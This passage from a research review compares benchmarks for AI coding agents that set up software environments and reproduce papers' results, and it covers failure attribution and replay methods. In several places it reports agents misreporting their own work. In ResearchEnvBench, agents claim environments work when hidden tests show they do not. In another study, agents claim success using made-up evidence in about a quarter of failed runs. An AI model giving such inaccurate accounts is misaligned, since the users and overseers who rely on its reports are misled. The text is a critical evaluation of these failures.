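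The choice of repositories affects what a setup benchmark tests as much as the success criterion does. The repositories in *Multi-Docker-Eval* include a library for secure network connections, a web-form toolkit and a time-tracking program, none of which needs a GPU. According to *DeployBench* (2026), which tests the deployment of research code, setup is difficult because versions drift over time and dependencies extend from Python packages to system libraries and GPU drivers. An agent can install each of these layers successfully and still end up with incompatible versions.

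### ResearchEnvBench's checks

Wang and colleagues selected 44 repositories created since January 2024, in areas from image generation to speech, by searching for signs of GPU use, distributed training and custom GPU code. The agent starts on a machine with two Nvidia GPUs and their driver but no machine-learning library and no tools for compiling GPU code. It may install software and add files, but it may not change the repository's own source code. When it finishes or runs out of time, the graders freeze the machine and run hidden tests:

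- **C0:** pyright counts the imports that match no installed package.
- **C1:** The training or inference entry point runs on an ordinary processor in the smallest workable configuration. (*Inference* means using a model that somebody has already trained.)
- **C2:** The machine-learning library can reach the GPU.
- **C3:** The environment can carry out computation on one GPU.
- **C4:** The environment can run the code across several GPUs.

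The agent also writes a report on what works, and the graders count the claims that their tests contradict.

| Agent | C1: processor | C2: GPU visible | C3: one GPU | C4: several GPUs | False claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.1-Codex | 17 of 29 (58.6%) | 35 of 44 (79.5%) | 19 of 43 (44.2%) | 11 of 32 (34.4%) | 4 |
| Claude Code, GLM-4.7 | 16 of 29 (55.2%) | 40 of 44 (90.9%) | 21 of 43 (48.8%) | 12 of 32 (37.5%) | 18 |
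| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 | 15 of 29 (51.7%) | 41 of 44 (93.2%) | 18 of 43 (41.9%) | 12 of 32 (37.5%) | 20 |
| NexAU, DeepSeek-V3.1-Nex-N1 | 16 of 29 (55.2%) | 41 of 44 (93.2%) | 21 of 43 (48.8%) | 11 of 32 (34.4%) | 16 |

An environment can pass a higher check without passing the one below it, although Wang and colleagues draw the checks as a pyramid. All four agents did much better on C2 than on C1, because a library can find the GPU even if the repository's own program cannot start. The percentages also refer to different sets of repositories, because the graders skip C1 where the code cannot run without a GPU and C4 where it does not support multiple GPUs.

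The drop from C2 to C3 remains despite this problem. Sonnet 4.5 made the GPU visible (C2) for 41 of the 44 repositories. The single-GPU check (C3) did not apply to one of the 44, so it applied to at least 40 of those 41, but only 18 repositories passed it. At least 22 environments therefore had a visible GPU but failed the check. The same calculation gives at least 15 for GPT-5.1-Codex, 18 for GLM-4.7 and 19 for the DeepSeek model.

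The further drop from one GPU to several may come entirely from testing different sets of repositories. GLM-4.7 passed the single-GPU test (C3) on 21 repositories and the multi-GPU test (C4) on 12. Eleven repositories support one GPU but not several. If all 12 repositories that passed C4 also passed C3, the other nine that passed C3 could all be among those 11, and no environment would have worked on one GPU but failed on two. The counts for the other agents allow the same explanation.

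The import check would have ranked the agents differently. GPT-5.1-Codex left the fewest imports unmatched, 23.6%, but was the worst at making the GPU visible. Every agent left about a quarter of imports unmatched, yet many of the repositories ran, so some of the missing packages were evidently not needed.

An environment can look finished and still be unable to run the code, as happened with Meta's `sapiens` repository. Its training code depends on `mmcv`, a computer-vision package that is partly ordinary Python and partly code that must be compiled for the exact versions of PyTorch (a widely used machine-learning library) and the GPU software on the machine. Two of the agents, GPT-5.1-Codex and the DeepSeek model, installed an `mmcv` that Python could import, and both passed the GPU check. But the compiled part, `mmcv._ext`, was missing, so the training code stopped as soon as it tried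 to load it. This caused failures on C1 and, in turn, on C3 and C4.

Installing more did not help. GPT-5.1-Codex spent 12.4 minutes on `sapiens` and built an 11.67 GB environment, nearly twice the size of its average environment. The DeepSeek model took 10.3 minutes and built one almost as large. A person who saw the error would know to look for a matching build of `mmcv`, but an agent would not see it without starting the training script.

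Wang and colleagues looked at runs that failed with Python's "module not found" error and found three recurring kinds of missing module: compiled GPU code, supporting tools such as `wandb` (which records training runs), and a second machine-learning framework that the agent had not expected. They do not give counts for the three kinds, and these runs provide little evidence of how common other problems were.

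The agents' reports were often unreliable. Most of their false claims were that something worked when the graders' test showed it did not. This was true of all 4 false claims by GPT-5.1-Codex, 17 of 18 by GLM-4.7, all 20 by Sonnet 4.5 and 14 of 16 by the DeepSeek model. On one repository for running language models, an agent reported that inference was ready, but the first test failed because a compiled package was missing. Wang and colleagues conclude that agents often assumed an environment was ready because the installation log showed no errors, instead of running the code.

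GPT-5.1-Codex made far fewer false claims than Sonnet 4.5, but it didn't build better environments. Its environments failed 66 applicable checks from C1 to C4, compared with 62 for Sonnet 4.5. It more often left a report field blank when it was unsure. This helps anyone deciding whether to trust the environment, but the number of false claims doesn't measure setup ability.

Some of the failures may have causes other than a bad environment. Wang and colleagues plan to add tests that allow for restricted datasets and model weights, which suggests that an unavailable download can currently be counted as a setup failure. The sample is also small, so the difference between 34.4% and 37.5% on C4 is one repository.

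### Planted errors in EnConda-Bench

In ResearchEnvBench, someone has to work backwards from a failed test to find the cause. *Process-Level Trajectory Evaluation for Environment Configuration in Software Engineering Agents* (Kuang, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents EnConda-Bench, which inserts mistakes into READMEs with correct installation instructions, so the location of the fault is known before the run begins. The mistake might be listing Python 3.6 as sufficient when the project needs 3.8, or putting the step that installs packages before the step that creates their environment.

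The construction has four steps:

1. Annotators check that the original repositories can be installed from their READMEs. This leaves 323 repositories.
2. Two models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, insert two errors per README with as few changes as possible. They also record the type of each error, a description and the correct fix.
3. GPT-4.1-mini writes an installation script that follows the faulty README exactly. If the script works and the tests pass, the error is harmless and Kuang and colleagues discard it. They use a small model here because a stronger one might quietly correct the mistake.
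4. GPT-4.1-mini also judges whether each error would really break the installation and whether the recorded fix is right. People then review what remains.

Kuang and colleagues split and merged the errors in the 1,230 READMEs that passed, producing a final set of 4,201 READMEs. The set has 9,471 errors, an average of about 2.25 per README, though most READMEs have one or two.

An agent has to list the errors it finds, with their types and suggested fixes, and then write an installation script. The graders compare the list with the record of planted errors. They also run the script, which passes only if the environment builds, the test files run correctly and the process exits normally.

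The best pairing was Repo2Run, a scaffold designed for environment setup, with Claude Sonnet 4. When it reported an error type, it was right 49.5% of the time (its *precision*), and it found 77.5% of the planted errors (its *recall*). The usual way to combine the two is the F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The reported F1 was 60.6%. The pairing described 52.2% of the errors correctly and suggested a correct fix for 47.3%, but only 22.9% of its scripts produced a working environment. Kuang and colleagues attribute this decline to difficulty acting on a diagnosis.

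A simpler explanation for much of the final drop is that fix accuracy is measured per error, while a working environment requires the agent to deal with every error in the README. If a README has two errors and the agent has an independent 47.3% chance of fixing each, it will fix both 22.4% of the time, which is almost exactly the observed rate. The table repeats the calculation for several other agents.

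| Agent | Correct fix per error | Expected if two fixes are needed | Working environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repo2Run, Claude Sonnet 4 | 47.3% | 22.4% | 22.9% |
| Repo2Run, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45.6% | 20.8% | 17.8% |
| OpenHands, Claude Sonnet 4 | 36.1% | 13.0% | 10.6% |
| SWE-Agent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 34.5% | 11.9% | 9.4% |
| Installamatic, Claude Sonnet 4 | 34.1% | 11.6% | 7.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 without a scaffold | 28.5% | 8.1% | 3.1% |

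This estimate is rough. READMEs with one error would raise the expected rate, those with more would lower it, and an agent may do well or badly on a whole repository. Even so, it leaves little to be explained by a separate difficulty in acting on a diagnosis, except when the language model has no scaffold and cannot try its own script. Agents do sometimes have this difficulty. Kuang and colleagues describe some that suggested the right command but left it out of the script, or that introduced new faults while making repairs. The pass rate on READMEs with a single planted error would better show how often this happens.

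The benchmark also lacks a control, since its results table has no row for agents working from the original, correct READMEs. A script can fail for reasons unrelated to the planted errors, such as a badly written command. If an agent got only 40% of the repositories working with the correct READMEs, most of its failures on the faulty versions would not be evidence of how it responds to the errors. The validation step has the same problem, because a bad script from GPT-4.1-mini would make a harmless error look serious.

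The scoring also relies heavily on GPT-4.1-mini, which helped decide which errors were valid and later judged whether the agents had described and fixed them correctly. Human reviewers agreed with its filtering 98.5% of the time, which suggests that most of the planted errors are valid. However, they reviewed only errors the model had accepted, so they could not catch valid ones it had rejected. The 98.5% figure also does not cover the model's grading of the agents' answers.

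An agent may be able to build a working environment without noticing the error planted in the README. Python projects often list their requirements in a separate file, and an experienced programmer may use that file and never follow the README. EnConda-Bench makes this less likely by telling agents to check the README for six named types of error before they write the script. That instruction also makes the task less like ordinary installation, where nobody tells you the documentation is wrong, and it may encourage the false alarms that keep precision below 50%.

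Planting errors is still a good idea because it gives every task a known fault at a known place, which natural failures rarely do. But each of these planted faults is a short passage of text with a short correction. The missing `mmcv` component was a different sort of problem, since repositories rarely state which compiled version a particular machine needs.

### HerAgent and the latest scores

The best scores on several setup benchmarks are now much higher. Li and colleagues' HerAgent divides the installation into blocks by purpose, such as system packages, the programming language, the project's dependencies and the testing tools. Each block has its own check, and when a block passes, HerAgent saves a copy of the container. If a later block fails, HerAgent first tries to repair that block. If the problem seems to come from an earlier step, it restores an earlier copy and continues from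 there. At the end, it repeats the whole installation in a clean container.

Li and colleagues compared HerAgent with an earlier agent on each of four benchmarks, using the same model for both, and then ran HerAgent with the stronger GPT-5.4. They count a task as solved if any of three attempts succeeds. The last column averages the success rates of the three rounds.

| Benchmark | Earlier agent | HerAgent, same model | HerAgent, GPT-5.4, any of three attempts | HerAgent, GPT-5.4, single attempt |
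|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExecutionAgent, 50 repositories | 66.0% | 70.0% | 80.0% | 67.3% |
| Repo2Run, 420 repositories | 86.0% | 87.1% | 94.0% | 82.3% |
| SetupBench, 54 repositories | 46.3% | 70.4% | 90.7% | 72.8% |
| Installamatic, 40 repositories | 52.0% | 85.0% | 92.5% | 80.0% |

The last two columns differ greatly. On SetupBench, GPT-5.4 solved 49 of the 54 tasks at least once but only 25 in all three attempts. The higher figure matters only to people who can test an environment and start again if it fails. The earlier agents' scores also follow different rules. The Installamatic score allows ten attempts, which makes HerAgent's improvement there more impressive.

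The SetupBench results also depend heavily on how HerAgent recovers from mistakes. When Li and colleagues made it rewrite the entire installation script after each failure, GPT-5.4's score dropped from 90.7% to 46.3%. In another version, HerAgent repaired the running container but did not add the repairs to its saved instructions. Its own checks passed for 66.7% of the tasks, but only 37.0% worked when HerAgent repeated the installation from scratch, and 25.9% passed the benchmark's test. An environment can therefore work on the machine where the agent built it but fail when rebuilt from the saved instructions. ResearchEnvBench would not detect this fault because it tests the machine as the agent left it, whereas Repo2Run and Installamatic test a container built from the agent's Dockerfile.

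In one of its successful runs, HerAgent had to start Cassandra, a database program. A command in the testing block failed, and HerAgent traced the problem to the earlier block that installed the dependencies. It restored the container from before that block, replaced a troublesome driver package, added some missing files and packages, and reran the later blocks, which then passed. This is close to the rerun needed to identify a decisive error, but HerAgent changed several things at once, and nobody checked whether retrying without changes would have worked.

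Li and colleagues also classified the remaining failures, excluding those with external causes such as network faults, which left 904 records. Missing dependencies accounted for 45.6% and conflicts between dependencies for 17.5%. Faulty scripts and unsuitable test commands each made up 12.5%. Two researchers assigned the causes independently and agreed on 70% of the records before discussing the rest, so the boundaries between categories are somewhat uncertain. The records also include failures by much weaker models, and three quarters of the repositories come from Repo2Run's collection of Python projects.

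### The randomized study with human users

Participants in the randomized study by Nadgir and colleagues instead wanted one result from each paper, and setup was just a step toward it. Their agent, GPT-5.4 in Codex CLI, worked without asking for approval but was instructed to stop and consult the user if two or three attempts failed to fix the same error.

The agent created and checked the environment by itself in all 25 assisted sessions. It installed the dependencies alone in 23 sessions and with human help in two. The paper's code then ran in every session, though a person helped in three and participants rated this step only a partial success in two others.

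Nadgir and colleagues also counted *blockers*, obstacles that delayed the agent or forced it to try something else. The agent fully or partly resolved all but 2 of 114, while people working without it left 11 of 60 unresolved. A separate count in the appendix gives 122 blockers over the 25 assisted sessions. Most of these (74) arose during setup, 40 arose while the code was running, and 8 arose while the agent was extracting or reporting results.

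Many of these obstacles were familiar. A language-processing package failed to load, so the agent replaced version 3.9 with 3.8.1. The code for an economics paper would not run in a current version of R, so the agent switched to version 4.0.3. In one session the code crashed with an obscure memory error, and the agent suggested the older version of R named in the README, which worked. A participant noted that following the README from the start could have saved more than half an hour.

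The human participants gave a less favorable account, reporting 30 substantial blockers in 11 of the sessions, 10 of which required them to intervene. Both accounts can be right, because the larger count includes many small obstacles and treats a problem as resolved even if a person helped solve it. GPT-5.4 also assisted with the larger count, so a model related to the agent was in effect reviewing the agent's work.

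A working environment did not guarantee the published result. Assisted sessions matched the paper's value, exactly or within the tolerance, 18 times out of 25, compared with 15 out of 25 for people working alone. Half of the failures among people working alone were due to the time limit.

### Why the results differ so much

In ResearchEnvBench, the agents passed the single-GPU check on fewer than half of the eligible repositories, but in the randomized study, the agent and its users got the code running every time. Newer models, easier repositories and looser criteria could each explain part of the difference.

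The effect of a newer model is clearest in HerAgent, where replacing GPT-4.1 with GPT-5.4 in the same scaffold raised the SetupBench score from 70.4% to 90.7%. But GPT-4.1 is considerably older than the models in ResearchEnvBench, so a closer comparison is the corrected CORE-Bench tasks, where agents also have to install the software themselves. Nadgir and colleagues found that, in Codex CLI with the same reasoning setting, GPT-5.1 solved 34 of the 39 tasks and GPT-5.4 solved 37. GPT-5.1-Codex, a close relative of GPT-5.1, passed the single-GPU check on only 19 of 43 repositories in ResearchEnvBench. The effect of changing the model therefore seems too small to explain most of the contrast, though GPT-5.1 did much worse in a later version of Codex CLI.

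The repositories probably matter more. Wang and colleagues looked for repositories with custom GPU code and distributed training, and they started agents on a machine with no machine-learning library installed. Half of the papers in the randomized study came from the social sciences. The rest had won awards at machine-learning conferences, so their code may be better documented than most. Nadgir and colleagues chose only papers whose code could run on one GPU or an ordinary processor, with data available for direct download and an expected computing time under 45 minutes. They also supplied a container with Python, R and some libraries already installed. HerAgent also scored high, but its four benchmarks may not represent software that needs a GPU.

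The criteria differ too. A participant's opinion that an agent was "helpful" is easier to earn than a pass from a hidden test, and a person who wants one number can skip any package that the number does not depend on. In one session, several R packages were not available for the installed version of R, and removing them did no harm because the chosen result did not need them. ResearchEnvBench, by contrast, requires the environment to support everything from a small run on a CPU to training on several GPUs. But running a paper's code to get a result is still demanding, so looser criteria cannot explain why the agent in the randomized study did this in every session.

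Having to report a result may also have helped the agent find setup problems in time. The agents in ResearchEnvBench stopped after an average of 7 to 13 minutes, often without having started the program that the graders would test. In the randomized study, the agent could not report a number until the code had run, so it would have hit a problem like the missing part of `mmcv` while it still had time to look for a fix. To help separate this effect from that of the model, one could run GPT-5.4 on ResearchEnvBench once with the original instructions and once with a requirement to run the entry point before stopping.

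## Finding the failing step in the record of a run

A benchmark of environment setup can show that an agent often installs software badly, but not whether a bad installation ruined a particular reproduction. Finding that out requires reading the trajectory, which can be very long. *Graphectory Viewer* (Jyu, Liu and Jabbarvand, 2026) measured 3,973 runs by coding agents and found an average of 35,664 lines per run. It also gave five people ten minutes to answer five questions about a collection of 25 runs, such as which one contained a command repeated at least 20 times. In total, the participants got 2 of their 25 answers right with an ordinary text viewer and 21 with a viewer that draws each run as a diagram. The test favored the new tool, because everyone used the text viewer first and the questions suited a diagram. Even so, these were simple questions with definite answers, and the reason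 a run failed is much harder to find.

### Rubrics, flags and human checks

With so much text, an analyst can have a language model read it first. The analyst writes a *rubric* describing what to look for, and the model flags the passages that match. A person then checks them.

Nadgir and colleagues did this with Docent, an online tool for analyzing agents' logs. They had a model check each run against a rubric that depended on its grade. The model checked runs graded wrong for signs that the agent had done the task properly, and runs graded right for a faulty procedure or final calculation. It also checked every run for answers the agent could have copied from a file that existed before the run. People then read all the failed runs and all the runs the model had flagged.

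This catches the model's false alarms, but not the problems it missed in successful runs. A rubric also covers only the behavior its author thought of. Nadgir and colleagues acknowledge that their rubrics have limits and that the model's judgments need to be validated by hand.

### Why 56 runs failed on CORE-Bench

Nadgir and colleagues also used Docent, this time with GPT-5.5, to assign a root cause to each of the 56 failures in 390 runs of the corrected CORE-Bench tasks. The runs came from ten agents, built from three models and four scaffolds.

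| Root cause | Claude Code | Codex CLI | OpenCode | CORE-Agent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong metric or computation | 2 | 2 | 0 | 14 | 18 |
| Timeout while repeating fixes | 3 | 0 | 8 | 3 | 14 |
| Gave up without an answer | 0 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Dependency failure | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Fell back on reading a figure or searching the web | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Timeout because a process was slow | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
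| Precision or rounding | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Wrong answer format | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **Failures** | **7** | **3** | **20** | **26** | **56** |
| **Runs** | **78** | **78** | **117** | **117** | **390** |

CORE-Agent usually failed by submitting a wrong answer. All of OpenCode's failures were timeouts, dependency problems or cases of giving up. But CORE-Agent had five hours per task and the other scaffolds had 45 minutes, so these failures don't establish that OpenCode is bad at installation and CORE-Agent at analysis. An agent that struggles with a package for an hour times out in OpenCode, while in CORE-Agent it still has four hours to try something else and may then submit a wrong answer.

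The CORE-Agent column also mostly shows how GPT-5.4 fails in that scaffold, because GPT-5.4 accounts for 19 of the 26 failures. Opus 4.5 accounts for the other seven, and Opus 4.6 for none.

More seriously, the categories mix causes of failure, such as "dependency failure", with ways a run can end, such as "timeout" and "gave up", so a single run can fit both. The table lists no dependency failures for CORE-Agent, yet the Opus 4.5 run that could not load rJava was a CORE-Agent run. That run must be in another row, presumably "wrong metric or computation", because the agent went on to submit a wrong value.

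The table also shows no dependency failures for Claude Code, but at least two of its seven failed runs had serious installation problems. One was the drug-grouping run, in which Opus 4.5 could not compile a package. In another, on a study of how people share political news, Opus 4.5 spent most of its 262 messages on packages. It had worked out the right answer from intermediate data when the time limit expired.

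Including the rJava run, at least nine failures involved installation trouble, rather than the six in the table. The true number is probably higher, since some of the 14 timeouts during repeated fixes may also have involved it. The table shows how runs ended, so it can't be used to calculate the share of failures that began in setup.

Labeling the cause separately from what happened afterwards would help. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026) does this for 263 failures in software tasks. Each failure has a primary label for the earliest mistake that the evidence supports as an explanation of the outcome, and secondary labels for any later problems, such as continuing to patch a workspace that was already broken. Under this scheme, the rJava run could have "package would not load" as its primary label and "changed the calculation" as a secondary one.

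### Does rewriting the code cause failure?

When a paper's code does not run, an agent can repair the specific fault or write its own version. Nadgir and colleagues found that agents succeeded in 95.2% of 269 cases in which they diagnosed the fault and made a targeted fix, compared with 67.8% of cases in which they wrote their own version.

Rewrites succeeded less often than fixes even on the same tasks, so the difference is not simply that agents rewrite code when a task is harder to repair. Nadgir and colleagues looked at the 26 tasks on which some runs used a fix and others a rewrite. Fixes succeeded 96% of the time and rewrites 68%, almost the same as before.

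Runs of the same task can still differ in difficulty. An agent that installs the wrong version of a package early on may face a much harder repair than one that does not. Codex CLI also used direct fixes more often than CORE-Agent (82% of the time versus 49%), so comparing fixes with rewrites partly means comparing the two agents.

The definition of a fix may also inflate the success rate for fixes. If the counts refer to runs, only 13 runs with a direct fix failed, but 14 timed out while repeating fixes, so at least one of those timeouts must have been left out of the "direct fix" group. An agent that tries five repairs without success and then rewrites the code may count only as a rewrite, and its failed repairs would not lower the success rate for fixes.

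Agents that read their answer off a figure passed 93% of the time if the paper's code had run cleanly, 47% if they had abandoned the original code, and 60% if they had given up on running anything. The low scores evidently come from runs that had already gone wrong, not from reading figures as a method. The same could be at least partly true of rewriting.

Rewriting the code is risky, as the wrong values in the drug-grouping task showed. But an agent that cannot repair the code would otherwise have no answer, and rewrites worked about two thirds of the time. The data do not show that telling agents never to rewrite would raise their scores.

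### Failed commands are a poor sign of failure

Agents seem to treat error messages as a bad sign. Nadgir and colleagues ran five agents in Codex CLI five more times each and asked them after each run how confident they were. The agents passed 93% of the time, but their average stated confidence was only 32.1%. Their confidence fell as the number of failed commands rose, although that number did not correlate with success. No agent could tell its correct answers from its incorrect ones better than chance, but this result is somewhat uncertain because there were few failures.

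Run length is no better a guide. In CORE-Agent, GPT-5.4 averaged 36.8 messages when it passed and 36.0 when it failed.

Errors are routine in research reproduction and machine-learning tasks. An agent can learn from a failed import which package to install, and several failed commands in a row may be part of steady progress. But a run that uses the wrong column of a dataset may not produce any error. Searching logs for error messages will therefore turn up many harmless problems and miss some fatal ones.

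### When failed runs go wrong

Zhao and colleagues give the most detailed account of how failures develop over time. They started with 3,843 runs on a benchmark of command-line tasks, by seven models in each of three scaffolds, and kept the 89 tasks for which they had runs from all 21 combinations. After removing invalid runs, they had 610 successes and 1,184 failures. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted labels for each run, and two people checked them independently against the full trajectory. The annotators dated three events in every failed run:

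- the decisive error, which in their judgment determined the outcome;
- *lock-in*, the point after which the agent never got back on course;
- the first visible sign that something was wrong.

Half of the failed runs had reached their decisive error by step 7, lock-in by about step 12 and a visible sign by about step 16. The median failed run lasted 27 steps.

The median delay between the decisive error and lock-in was one step. The median step at which lock-in occurred was five steps later than the median step for the decisive error, because long delays in some runs can shift the lock-in median without changing the typical delay. In 239 runs, the agent had more than ten steps in which to recover.

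Zhao and colleagues attribute 57.9% of the decisive errors to misuse of information the agent had. The most common type, at 30.7% of all failures, was acting on an unchecked assumption. In one run, an agent had to create a shared folder and tried `sudo`, a command that runs other commands with administrator rights. The error message showed that `sudo` was not installed, but the agent concluded that it lacked permission and created the folder in the wrong place. It was apparently already logged in as the administrator and could have run the same command without `sudo`.

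A lack of knowledge or skill accounted for another 32.8% of failures, and problems in the environment for 9.4%. Environment problems probably cause a larger share of failures in research reproduction, because the command-line tasks came with a prepared container. Zhao and colleagues also left out runs that timed out or ended abnormally. On CORE-Bench, timeouts made up 17 of the 56 failures, and many of those agents were still trying to fix something.

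Only 18% of the failed runs ended quickly after lock-in. In 24% of the failed runs, the agent then mainly tried to fix the wrong problem, and these runs used 39% of all steps taken after lock-in. Agents also claimed success using made-up evidence in 26% of the failed runs, usually at or after lock-in. An agent's final message is therefore weak evidence of what happened earlier in the run.

Visible signs of error were about equally common in successful runs (74%) and failed ones (72%), which fits the finding about failed commands. But agents reacted to at least one such sign in 92% of the successful runs, compared with 37% of the failed runs before lock-in. Part of that difference comes from how Zhao and colleagues measured it. A successful run has no lock-in, so the agent has the whole run to react, while an agent in a failed run may have had only a step or two.

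The human annotators agreed closely, with a kappa of at least 0.94 for the three dates and 0.83 for the causes. (Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the amount expected by chance.) But both annotators started from the same draft, which may have led them to the same mistakes. Also, no one reran the failures with the decisive error corrected. "Lock-in" means that the agent did not recover, though a better agent might have recovered from the same point.

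### How well models name the failing step

If a language model could reliably name the decisive error, developers could diagnose thousands of failures without reading the logs, but in 2025 models were far from able to do this. Zhang and colleagues tested them on Who&When, a collection of 184 labeled failures from multi-agent systems. The models read the whole log at once, went through it one step at a time, or repeatedly chose which half contained the error. The best accuracy was 53.5% for naming the responsible agent and 14.2% for naming the step. Most research-reproduction benchmarks run a single agent, so the accuracy for naming the step is the relevant figure for them.

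*TRAIL* (2025) instead tests whether a model can find and classify all the errors in a run. It contains 148 runs with 841 annotated errors, nearly six per run, according to *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026). A model that found every error would still have to work out which ones mattered.

Newer models are much stronger at this, but some of the datasets used to test them have serious flaws. Who&When Pro, a successor to Who&When, has 12,326 labeled runs with errors planted at known steps. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found that in one part of the dataset, the agent's written reasoning stops after the planted error. In that part, a rule that ignores the agent's actions and picks the last step with any reasoning is right 99.7% of the time.

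Labels on natural failures can have a similar weakness. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) examined 596 failures in simulated airline and retail customer service. Rules based only on a step's position in the run matched the usual labels up to 96.4% of the time. The study then checked, after each step, whether the remaining correct actions could still produce the right final state. Only 66 of the failures (11.1%) contained a step that turned a recoverable situation into an unrecoverable one. On those 66, the position rules did no better than chance.

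The other 530 failures had no such turning point, perhaps because the agent left something undone instead of doing something irreversible. Those runs may have no single failing step. Research reproduction probably has many failures like this, since an agent can usually reinstall a package or rerun a script until its time runs out.

Access to the environment can also help a judge. *AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared models that only read a record with models that could also use tools to inspect the final state or look things up. The models with tools scored 0.13 higher on the F1 measure, averaging 0.72. The models only had to decide whether the work was correct, which is easier than finding the step that ruined it.

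### Correcting a step and rerunning

The definition of a decisive error refers to what would happen if someone corrected it. Pakhomov and Nijkamp point out that AgentLocate, a recent attribution method, uses this definition but only has a model reason about the correction while it reads the log. *Replay* carries the correction out. *DoVer* (2025) applied the idea to multi-agent systems, treating each diagnosis as a hypothesis to test by changing the run. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, added a control for luck. Their procedure has four steps:

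1. Restore the environment and the agent's history to the point just before the suspected step.
2. Carry out a corrected action in place of the original one.
3. Let the same agent continue to the end, five times.
4. Repeat the process with the agent's original action as a placebo, again five times.

The score is the difference between the two success rates:

causal repair = success rate with the correction − success rate with the original action

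Canale and Soulis used 62 failed runs from a simulated online shop, where agents issued refunds, handled recalls and updated stock. They asked 13 models to read each run, choose a step and propose one replacement action. Grok 4.7's corrections raised the success rate the most, by 51.3 points, and Claude Haiku 5.5's the least, by 32.3. No difference between models was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. These scores are not comparable with the 14.2% on Who&When, because a model earns credit for any correction that works, not for matching a label. They show that models in 2026 can often find a useful place to intervene.

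Checking whether models agreed on the failing step was a poor substitute for testing the correction. GPT-6 Astra chose the most popular step on 87% of the failures, more than any other model, but ranked eighth for causal repair. Diagnoses can also change when repeated; GPT-6 Luna diagnosed the same failures twice and chose the same step only 74% of the time.

In one of the replayed failures, an agent had to compensate a customer for late deliveries. The grader rejected the run because the email to the customer was missing or incomplete. The models proposed corrections at three different steps.

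| Correction | Models that proposed it | Successes with the correction | Successes with the original action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 34: look up an order | 3 | 1 or 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Step 42: change a refund | 1 | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Step 43: send a different email | 9 | 4 or 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

Correcting either step 34 or step 43 could make the run succeed, so there was more than one reasonable choice for the failing step. Choosing the earliest decisive error would point to step 34, although changing the email worked more often. Changing the refund made things worse, but a failed correction does not rule out the suspected step, because the replacement may have been wrong.

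The placebo at step 42 repeated the original refund and then let the agent continue, which gave it another chance to write the email. The run succeeded three times out of five, so the faulty email may have been partly bad luck rather than an inability to write a correct one.

### Chance, and failures with several causes

The placebo matters because agents often recover by themselves. When Canale and Soulis restored runs at random steps and repeated the original action, 27.7% of the continuations succeeded. Without a control, those successes would have looked like repairs. The rate varies greatly between settings, so a developer can't rely on a figure from someone else's agent. The rate was higher in the math system that *MASIF* tested, while Canale and Soulis cite 6.90% for unguided reruns in SymTrace, another replay study.

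Five repetitions are also very few for judging a single failure. Suppose a run succeeds four times out of five with the correction and once out of five without it. Even if the correction made no difference, the five successes would split at least this unevenly by chance about 21% of the time. Averages over dozens of failures are much more reliable than a judgment about any one.

If a run contains two errors that are each enough to cause failure, a test of single steps would wrongly clear both. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) deals with interacting steps by using Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing credit. For two errors, A and B, let v be the success rate after correcting the errors in brackets. The credit for correcting A is

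½ × [v(A) − v(none)] + ½ × [v(A and B) − v(B)]

The credit for correcting A is the average of the benefit of correcting it first and the benefit of correcting it second. If the agent succeeds 80% of the time after both corrections and never after only one, each correction gets a credit of 0.4. Each also gets 0.4 if either correction alone raises the success rate from zero to 80% and the second adds nothing. The developer has to fix both problems in the first case but only one in the second, so the success rates after each correction alone and after both are more useful than the credits.

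### What replay would take in a research repository

Runs in the online shop were easy to restore because its tools always gave the same output for the same input. Real software is less predictable. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) tried to replay 94 runs on SWE-bench, a benchmark of problems in real software projects, and reproduced 70 of them exactly. Most mismatches came from commands whose output changes each time, such as those that print a random token. Replays of research code can also differ because downloaded files may have changed and training can vary from run to run.

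Two machines can print the same text while differing in ways that matter later, so matching output is not a complete check either. *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) therefore separates whether a restored run is fit for analysis from whether a repair would work. Saving a copy of the container during the original run would avoid repeating every command, but someone has to arrange this before the failure. *DoVer* reports that adding such saved states to existing systems took considerable engineering work.

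Replay also requires many runs. Testing one suspected step in each of the 56 CORE-Bench failures, with five continuations for the correction and five for the placebo, would take 560 partial runs, more than the 390 full runs that produced the failures. Testing every step would take many times more, so methods of reading logs are still needed to choose which steps to test.

Strong agents may produce few repeatable failures to test. Canale and Soulis tried to collect failures from Qwen 3.8 Flash, which passed 92% of a set of tasks on the first attempt. Only three of its failures recurred reliably enough to be candidates for testing, and the agent still succeeded 60% to 80% of the time when Canale and Soulis restarted those runs without a correction.

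A narrower experiment could test whether rewriting a paper's code causes failure. Researchers would save the container whenever an agent was about to abandon the original code. From each saved state, they would run the agent several times with an instruction to keep repairing the code and several times with permission to rewrite it. Both groups of runs would start with the same broken installation and the same time remaining, so a difference in success could not be due to one group having harder cases.

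## Failures caused by the benchmark or the scaffold

Reading logs and replaying runs both start from the grader's result. If the grader rejects a correct answer, the analyst searches for a mistake that the agent never made, while a lucky guess that the grader accepts gives the analyst no reason to look. The scaffold can also cause a run to fail when the model would otherwise have completed it. Both problems were found on CORE-Bench in late 2025, when one model's score on the Hard level rose from 42% to 95% in under two weeks.

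### How the developers came to declare CORE-Bench solved

In November 2025, CORE-Bench's developers reported that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 42% of the benchmark's Hard tasks in their standard scaffold, CORE-Agent. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, which makes the model, then ran it in Anthropic's own scaffold, Claude Code, and got 78%. Carlini also noticed that the grader had rejected some correct answers. The developers spent three days checking the results by hand and raised the score to 95%. On December 3, they announced in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* that they would treat the Hard level as solved.

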